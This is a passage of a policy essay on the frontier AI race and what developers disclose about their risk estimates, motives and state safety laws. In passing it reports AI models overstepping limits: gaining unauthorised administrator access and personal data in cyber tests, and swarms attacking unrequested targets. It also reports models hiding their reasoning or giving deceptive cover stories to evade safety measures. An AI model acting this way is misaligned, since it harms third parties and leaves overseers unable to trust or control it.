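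Even if rivals ignore an estimate, governments may act on it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In his example, three racing laboratories get through the period of AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory lengthens it much less. In his model, the race is not slowed by a White House agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. Legislators deciding whether to impose a speed limit would need to know how dangerous the developers themselves believed the race to be.

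Publishing a risk estimate could do harm by advertising how powerful the technology is. A government that hears AI might kill everyone may decide that it had better control AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse. A low estimate could also speed up the race, since racing is the only stable outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is small. But the extra speed does less harm if the low estimate is accurate, and outsiders can correct a wrong estimate only if they have seen it.

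In any case, such warnings are already public. Hubinger of Anthropic made his estimate public in September 2026, and that same month Amodei, his chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support. Their response is some evidence that rivals do not automatically treat a warning as a reason to speed up, but it is weak evidence because they can support a slowdown publicly without acting on it. Axios quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complaining that technology companies have long said one thing and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite.

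Bostrom gives a reason for outsiders to see risk estimates in particular. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it does not increase other kinds of openness too much.

Disclosure can spill over to rivals, since the best evidence for an estimate may be an experiment that shows them how to go faster. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which concerns government AI safety institutes, points out that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can also help people misuse it. Showing the evidence only to trusted institutions reduces the risk, but every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and companies that lose trust in an institute may stop volunteering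 information. This is a good reason to withhold particular experiments, but a developer can still publish the estimate, the outline of its reasoning and what would change its mind.

### Motives

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risk that talking about AI as a race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict more likely. An executive who says "we are racing because China is" may be telling the truth and still make the race more dangerous, because Chinese officials may take the statement as a threat and American officials may take it as a reason not to regulate.

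However, the technology industry has already promoted the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that this story obscures the political and economic realities that shape how AI develops. If talking about a race is dangerous, companies should do less of it in public, but the danger does not justify hiding any other reasons they have for racing.

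A slogan about China is also much less informative than a full account of motives, in which the executive would have to say how much of her reason was fear, money or ambition, and what would persuade her to stop. Grace observes that people use the need to win to justify both imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, and that both justifications depend on going fast being in the racers' interest. Others can check that only if the racers say what they hope to gain.

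Rivals could also learn something useful from such an account. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a table of pay-offs in which two sides each receive 3 if neither races. If only one races, it still receives 3 and the other gets 0. A side that expects its rival to hold back therefore gains nothing by racing, though it may still race for fear of ending up with 0. If both sides race out of that fear and neither admits it, each will take the other's speed as a sign of ambition.

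Candour is hardest to defend when a developer's motives are ugly. A developer that wanted to dominate its rivals would increase their enmity by saying so. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, public capabilities and µ = 2, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%. So honesty could make the race more dangerous. But suspicious rivals probably assume the worst already, and a rule that excused this developer from explaining itself would protect the executive whose motives the public most needs to know. Investors would also benefit from knowing them, since an executive who wants power may be less likely to stop racing than one who fears catastrophe. Governments would know better how far to trust the executive's advice on regulation.

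A developer that wants to keep something secret for everyone's safety should be able to say, at least in outline, what a rival would do with it. It can often do this for training methods, security weaknesses, launch dates and the exact size of a narrow lead. Thompson's open debate about the rules of secrecy could settle how long such things stay hidden. A developer will seldom be able to do so for its estimate of the danger or the conditions under which it would stop. Disclosing its motives may sometimes provoke a rival, but it would not help the rival build anything, and the companies already disclose the most provocative motive when they say they have to beat China.

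## What must developers disclose about their risks and motives?

Frontier developers seldom have a good safety reason to hide their estimates of the danger, the conditions under which they would stop, or their motives. Three American states have passed laws that make developers disclose some of this, and securities law requires more from any company that sells shares to the public. Lawmakers did not write these rules to help people judge a developer's claim that it has to race, so this section first sets out what people would need to know to do that.

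### An honest account of racing

A leader who believes the race argument and wants the people it endangers to be able to check it would have to tell them at least five things.

1. The size of the danger. This takes two figures, the chance of catastrophe if the developer stays out and the chance if it joins, because the argument depends on the difference between them.
2. The reasoning behind those figures, including how the developer expects its rivals to react and who inside the company disagrees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Among eight billion people, the two ends of that range differ by 1.2 billion expected deaths, so it matters what would move him from one end to the other.
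3. The safety work that the developer gave up for speed, such as tests it cut short or models its staff began using before anyone had finished checking them.
4. The financial interest of the company and its leaders, meaning what they gain if the race goes on and lose if it stops.
5. The evidence that would make the developer stop, described precisely enough for an outsider to recognise it.

If a developer's leaders relied on a guess about the risk when they decided to race, that guess is part of their reasoning. The developer could object that nobody can calculate the chance of something that has never happened, and that a published number would make a guess look like a measurement. Its leaders can still publish the guess as a range and explain how little they trust it.

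### What three states require

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and address catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model escaping its developer's control.

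By the day they release a new frontier model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety if published, as long as they describe what they removed and why. Thompson might approve, since a legislature openly debated which secrets companies may keep. But the trade secret exemption can let companies withhold information to protect their profits even when secrecy makes no one safer.

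SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith. An executive who privately expected a catastrophe could therefore break the law by publicly calling her models harmless. She probably would not break it if she published the required summaries and otherwise kept quiet about what she expected.

A developer must publish the report only when it makes a model available to outsiders. For models that its own staff use, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The reason given in the final text for confidentiality is that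 releasing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold details of an unfixed weakness, but it doesn't justify withholding whether the developer thinks the danger rose or fell last quarter.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same outline. New York requires developers to report incidents sooner, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers there must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of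 their models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law's timetable and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
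| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by its release | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by its release | The same kinds of document, plus material from audits |
| Who hears about serious incidents, and when | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state, within 72 hours | The emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
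| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for later violations |

The invented executive cancelled two weeks of tests on her model's biological-weapons safeguards because a rival was about to release. Under SB 53, if her company's framework had promised those tests, the state could fine the company for breaking its promise, and the company could not lawfully claim to have kept it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", she could summarise the four weeks of tests she did run and never mention the rival. The company could also rewrite its framework and take up to 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, by which time customers might have been using the model for weeks.

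Developers can be fined for breaking promises they write themselves, so they have a reason to promise less. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to build up their industry, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Illinois's audits should make it harder to break a promise secretly, but a developer can still pass them by keeping weak promises.

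### What the fines cost

Most of these duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, or about seventeen and a half hours of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which is $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

If disclosing an awkward test result delayed a launch and cost Anthropic 1% of one week's revenue, it would lose nearly $13 million. Hiding the result and paying a single maximum fine would be cheaper, even if the state were certain to find out. California lawmakers cut their planned maximum fine from $10 million, and New York lawmakers cut their planned penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. According to AI Law Wiki, a developer that fails to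 file its disclosures in New York pays $1,000 a day, which over a year would equal about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

A developer that breaks these laws could face fines for several violations at once, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general might frighten its customers far more than the fines would. But in California only the attorney general can seek fines, and New York's law does not let private citizens sue either, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The people whom the race endangers therefore depend on an official deciding to sue.

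### Warnings for shareholders

Investors have a stronger position, because they can generally sue for their losses if they bought shares on the strength of a misleading prospectus. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Given the lawyers' incentive, that length is weak evidence of candour, but some of the contents are startling.

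Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. It also said the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan quotes these passages, and Mills quotes another in which Anthropic admits that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than it can develop and put in place matching safety measures.

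The prospectus also disclosed that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report these break-ins, because the critical safety incidents it covers generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls.

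Even so, a prospectus describes risks to the company. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which "could adversely affect our business", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

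Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a wider good. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects, but Chakravorti says its disclosures describe effort more than results. He focuses mostly on harms that have already happened, such as a fraud algorithm wrongly flagging people in the Netherlands. A statement like the one he proposes would also be a natural place for a developer to explain the danger of racing, though it would have to cover people who bought nothing from the developer.

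Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its own candour as a risk because people who sue the company could cite its warnings about AI. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore discourage developers from saying more than they must, even when people outside the company need that candour. Legislators could reduce this problem by barring the use of honest risk estimates to prove liability, while still punishing dishonest ones.

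The prospectus reveals more about motives than the state laws require. The founders wrote that they had started Anthropic in large part to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had written that the same process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company can believe both that this process is dangerous and that it will lose its business without it. But people who read only the essay would not learn how much money depends on whether the company pursues it.

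Mowshowitz also complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which lets a writer describe a danger without saying who creates it. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Investors get even this much only because Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public, since a developer that raises money privately doesn't have to publish a prospectus.

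### A testing framework that the public cannot read

A government could make up for developers' limited public disclosure by examining models itself and telling citizens how it does so. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the White House described the framework only in general terms and did not say what it contains, which companies take part or what legal authority it rests on. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested documents on the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them.

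The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* in November 2026. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it withheld the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged communications within the government.

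Keeping the exact tests secret can be justified, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government looks for. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning which law authorises the framework or which companies have agreed to it. The framework fails even Thompson's test of second-order publicity, because the rules themselves are secret.

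The secrecy also weakens a defence developers might use, that the government has reviewed their models, because people would have to trust a review whose standards they cannot read. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government could object to the speed of the race or only to particular models.

### What no rule reaches

The laws come closest to requiring the first two disclosures on the list, the size of the danger and the reasoning behind it, because developers must publish summaries of their assessments. But SB 53 deals with models one at a time. It does not require a developer to estimate the danger of the whole race, say how its own entry changed that danger, or give any numerical estimate. Five developers could each accurately report that their latest model poses little risk, and the public would still not know that all five expected the next few years to be extremely dangerous.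 Because the reporting requirement depends on a computing threshold, a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations also does not have to report on it under this law.

No rule requires a developer to disclose safety work that it gave up for speed, unless giving it up breaks a published promise. Developers also don't have to say what would make them leave the race. A framework must describe the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the safeguards that follow, but a developer can satisfy this by promising better safeguards at each threshold, without describing a result that would make it stop. Securities law covers much of the financial interest, but only for companies that sell shares publicly. The state laws do not cover the leaders' reasons for racing.

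Motives would be difficult to legislate about because no inspector can see them. A legislature could still require developers to disclose evidence of them, such as an executive's shareholdings, any bonus tied to a launch date and the minutes of the meeting where the developer decided to shorten a test. Disclosure of cancelled tests would be even easier to require. A developer could list the tests it had planned for each model, mark those it did not finish and explain why. This would take little time or money and would not help a rival build anything, and the developer could leave out details that would help an attacker.

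### What insiders believe

The state laws focus on individual models, which helps to explain how a developer can comply fully while its own staff are terrified. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but stressed that the risk from current models remained low. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors. A report on any current model could therefore be accurate without mentioning the risk he feared.

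Hubinger was writing in support of Jacob Coxon, the departing Anthropic researcher. AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts about his resignation reached 100 million people. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and Hubinger said he was correct. City AM also reported the views of Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their human overseers. Speaking for himself, Marks said developers think their technology could wipe out humanity and keep building it partly because of commercial pressure.

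These statements do not show that Anthropic was hiding its leaders' fears, since Hubinger's figure is close to the bottom of the range that Amodei has given publicly. Amodei maintains that the company has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". Marks's remark about commercial pressure is more awkward for the company, because that motive is not part of the race argument. If commercial pressure keeps developers going, some of their speed may have nothing to do with the danger of a careless rival. But Marks did not say how much of the speed it explains, and no one outside the companies can work it out.

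Staff appear to be more worried about the models the public cannot use. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, including some that hid their reasoning or gave a deceptive cover story for it. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit.

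Anonymous sources may be unusually worried, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these fears are in companies that employ thousands. Still, the account concerns the models about which the public learns least under the state laws. In California, a developer can warn the Office of Emergency Services about them in confidence. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information, so readers may be unable to tell which company had an incident. Officials may pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, which allows some accountability with very little publicity.

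OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. That delay is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than its promise is, and it counts against Mowshowitz's impression in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Neither company's reply included the test results that worried the staff. Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could report on such tests if they were free to publish.

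Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of lobbying against what they say in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded that the company did not yet have such a policy and called that "the big issue".

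Ball's answer is frank, but it addresses incident reports, whereas Bores had complained about audits. A company can oppose a particular audit bill in good faith, perhaps because there are too few competent auditors or because an audit might expose details of its security. The public can weigh such a reason only if the company gives it. Federal lobbying reports show which bills a company lobbied on and roughly how much it spent, but not which changes it requested. A developer that says it races only because nobody will impose a common limit on speed could publish every amendment it has requested from legislators, so that people can see whether it has asked for such a limit.

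## Do AI leaders' strategy essays justify racing to the public?

No law requires executives to explain why they race, but some have tried. In 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published several long essays on the dangers of AI and the pace of its development, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written about the subject since 2015.

### Five tests

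The writers on dirty hands and publicity suggest five questions to ask of such an essay.

1. Does it address the people the race endangers? A defence written for legislators and investors may leave out what everyone else would want to know.
2. Does it admit a wrong, or at least a cost, that the company imposes on those people? Walzer looked for this admission because it shows that the leader still takes the broken rule seriously.
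3. Does it give premises that outsiders can check? Gutmann and Thompson asked officials for information as well as reasons.
4. Does it say what would change the author's course? A plea of necessity lasts only as long as the danger does.
5. Does it answer objections, including those of people who think the company should stop?

A poor score doesn't show that the decision to race was wrong, because a leader may have been right to race and still explain it badly. A leader who sincerely believes that racing wrongs nobody will fail the second test, but then has to show that joining the race made people safer.

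### Amodei's case in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then considers what a national security adviser should fear from them. Early readers treated the essay largely as a policy paper. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, and Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, assessed its policy recommendations.

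Amodei makes the case against stopping in roughly a paragraph near the end of his essay. He says the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had the transistor. He argues that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He cannot see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop. He concludes that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable".

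If these first steps of the race argument are true, Anthropic could not prevent powerful AI by staying out. It doesn't follow that Anthropic lowers the danger by joining, or that it has to go fast. Amodei goes on to describe a way of going slower. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, so export controls would give the democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He would deal with the race between companies inside the democracies through industry standards and regulation. By this account, full speed is necessary only because governments have not adopted these measures. Amodei blames what he calls "the trap", in which the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn make even simple restraints hard to impose, but Anthropic is competing for the same money.

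Outsiders can check some of his premises, such as the state of Chinese chip production or his statement that filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. They can hardly check his claim that "our odds are good", because he gives no figure.

Amodei wants regulation to be as light as possible, partly because it can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks". The same concern about consent ought to apply to people who are unwilling to bear the risks, since a company that builds powerful AI imposes those risks on them. He also writes that the Chinese people have no voice in their government's actions, but he does not discuss their lack of a voice in Anthropic's.

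He does list AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and various other governments. Few executives would say this, and he acknowledges that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to do so. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control these companies. He is admitting that companies like his are dangerous, though the admission concerns what they might do with powerful AI and not the risk they impose by building it. He also reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He offers this as part of a response to unemployment and inequality, so it isn't a penalty in Walzer's sense, and the donors presumably choose where the money goes.

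In the essay, Amodei responds most thoroughly to people who think the danger is exaggerated. He addresses the objections that experiments showing bad behaviour are artificial, that many AI systems would keep one another in check, and that companies would notice problems before release. He also argues at some length against the view that disaster is inevitable. He says much less to people who accept that the danger is real but uncertain and conclude that he should stop.

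He allows that much stronger action might one day be justified, given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". But he is talking about regulation, and he doesn't say what such evidence would look like.

### What changed his mind

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by June, Anthropic was saying the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the meeting of AI and politics to two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

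Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

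This is the best answer in any of his essays to what would change his course, because he names the evidence that moved him and makes a dated forecast. By September 2027 readers will know whether AI systems have gained that ability, or at least whether laboratory tests point that way. But he named the evidence only after it had persuaded him. The January essay set no threshold, so nobody could have told him in August that it had been crossed.

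Amodei also thinks the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He says the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying how to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but he also says that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing. People could have started deliberating in 2023 whether or not the models were worth studying.

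Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's remark that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei offered this as a reason to let in outside evaluators. Ball complains that he never says who he would explain his models to once he understood them.

### The race to the top

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) supplied the premise that was missing in January. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders expected the company to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. In the notation used earlier for the race argument, he claims that *q*, the risk with Anthropic in the race, is lower than *p*, the risk without it.

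Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and shows that a company can do so and still succeed. Other companies then copy it because they are competing for the same staff, customers and good press. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He stresses that a "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

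He admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". That acceleration could make *q* larger than *p*. He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record still validates the strategy. He does not estimate the size of either effect, so readers cannot tell which is larger.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used illustrative figures to argue that stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic: things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead and 60% of the time with anyone else. On those figures, if joining the race gives Anthropic a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk of disaster falls from 40% to about 33%. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, and their risk rises from 40% to 50%,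 the total risk returns to 40% and joining has achieved nothing. Whether the race to the top helps therefore depends heavily on how rivals respond, and Amodei's evidence on that is mostly anecdotal.

Some of Amodei's own evidence counts against the race to the top. In January he reported that some, but not all, other companies had adopted filters against biological weapons, and he feared that companies would drop the filters to save money. He called this a problem that no single company could solve by voluntary action. The following month, Anthropic used similar reasoning to justify relaxing its promise to pause. Good practices may spread only when companies give up little by adopting them. If so, the race to the top is least effective at getting companies to go slower, the precaution that matters most here.

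Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the recruiting story appealing but rejects the overall trade-off. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. That might be worthwhile if the top were high enough, but he thinks Anthropic's is "still woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can run the race to the top from second place. His broader complaint is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify the strategy.

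### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In the November essay, Amodei still opposes a pause, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

Amodei pleads necessity when he calls a pause "infeasible", but "undesirable" means that he would not want one even if he could have it. A leader with dirty hands regrets that the better option was unavailable, whereas Amodei is saying that building AI, at a careful speed, is the better option. That is a justification, and it gives him nothing to atone for. His argument therefore rests partly on the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases. Many people would accept some risk for a cure, but they would usually expect to be asked first.

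The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both adjectives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, praises Amodei for publishing his thoughts but argues that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. American companies should resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead over China, so some agreement with China is probably unavoidable. On this view, Amodei has called a pause infeasible before anyone has seriously attempted one.

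The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more modest option, in which a company stops its own training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. If the pause influenced nobody, the company would have lost some months. Irving's proposal is hard to dismiss as infeasible, especially for Anthropic, which announced a small pause of its own later that month.

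Amodei adds in brackets that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Very little would trigger this commitment, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible and still think the present attempt will probably fail. A condition based on how likely Anthropic was to succeed on its current schedule would be more useful. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would change his belief, so outsiders could never show that the condition had been met.

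### Six weeks

Still, Anthropic has slowed down. Amodei announced in November that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

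It was Anthropic's second slowdown of the year. Over the summer the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet set criteria before returning to product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

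Lifland's group estimated that the November delay, which postpones the training run while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Each day of delayed training therefore puts them off by one to two hours, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low. Anthropic's experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research has a larger effect in the group's model. If the company kept to that rule throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

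These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only time. Six weeks of better security could matter a great deal if it stopped someone from stealing an AI model's weights. But the figures suggest that a delay can greatly affect a company's commercial position even when the people at risk would barely notice it.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to know. Anthropic could show it to an evaluator without helping any rival, since the dates have passed.

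### OpenAI's essays

Pachocki (2026) published a warning in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, six days before Amodei called for slower progress. He recalls seeing results in 2023 that convinced him and a colleague they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now strongly expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

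He goes further than Amodei in admitting that no laboratory, including his own, can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also says that one of OpenAI's main safety methods, reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, is becoming less effective, which people exposed to the risks of AI need to know.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that society needs powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. But in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. He promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but doesn't say how anyone would know when that is needed.

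虎嗅网's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us") accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself. It argues that if OpenAI has to be fastest and everybody ought to slow down, only the first will ever happen. This is a little unfair, because Pachocki offers to hold back OpenAI's own models. The commentary makes a better point about responsibility. Pachocki says that people grow AI systems rather than design them, and Amodei uses similar language. The commentary counters that people choose the data, the training goal and the method, and can switch the training off. Talk of growing makes the danger sound like a natural event that nobody controls.

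The same author tells Chinese readers that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international safety standards would turn the leading countries' position into law. Pachocki and Amodei both want international coordination, so they need to persuade people who think like this, which they can't do by writing only for Americans.

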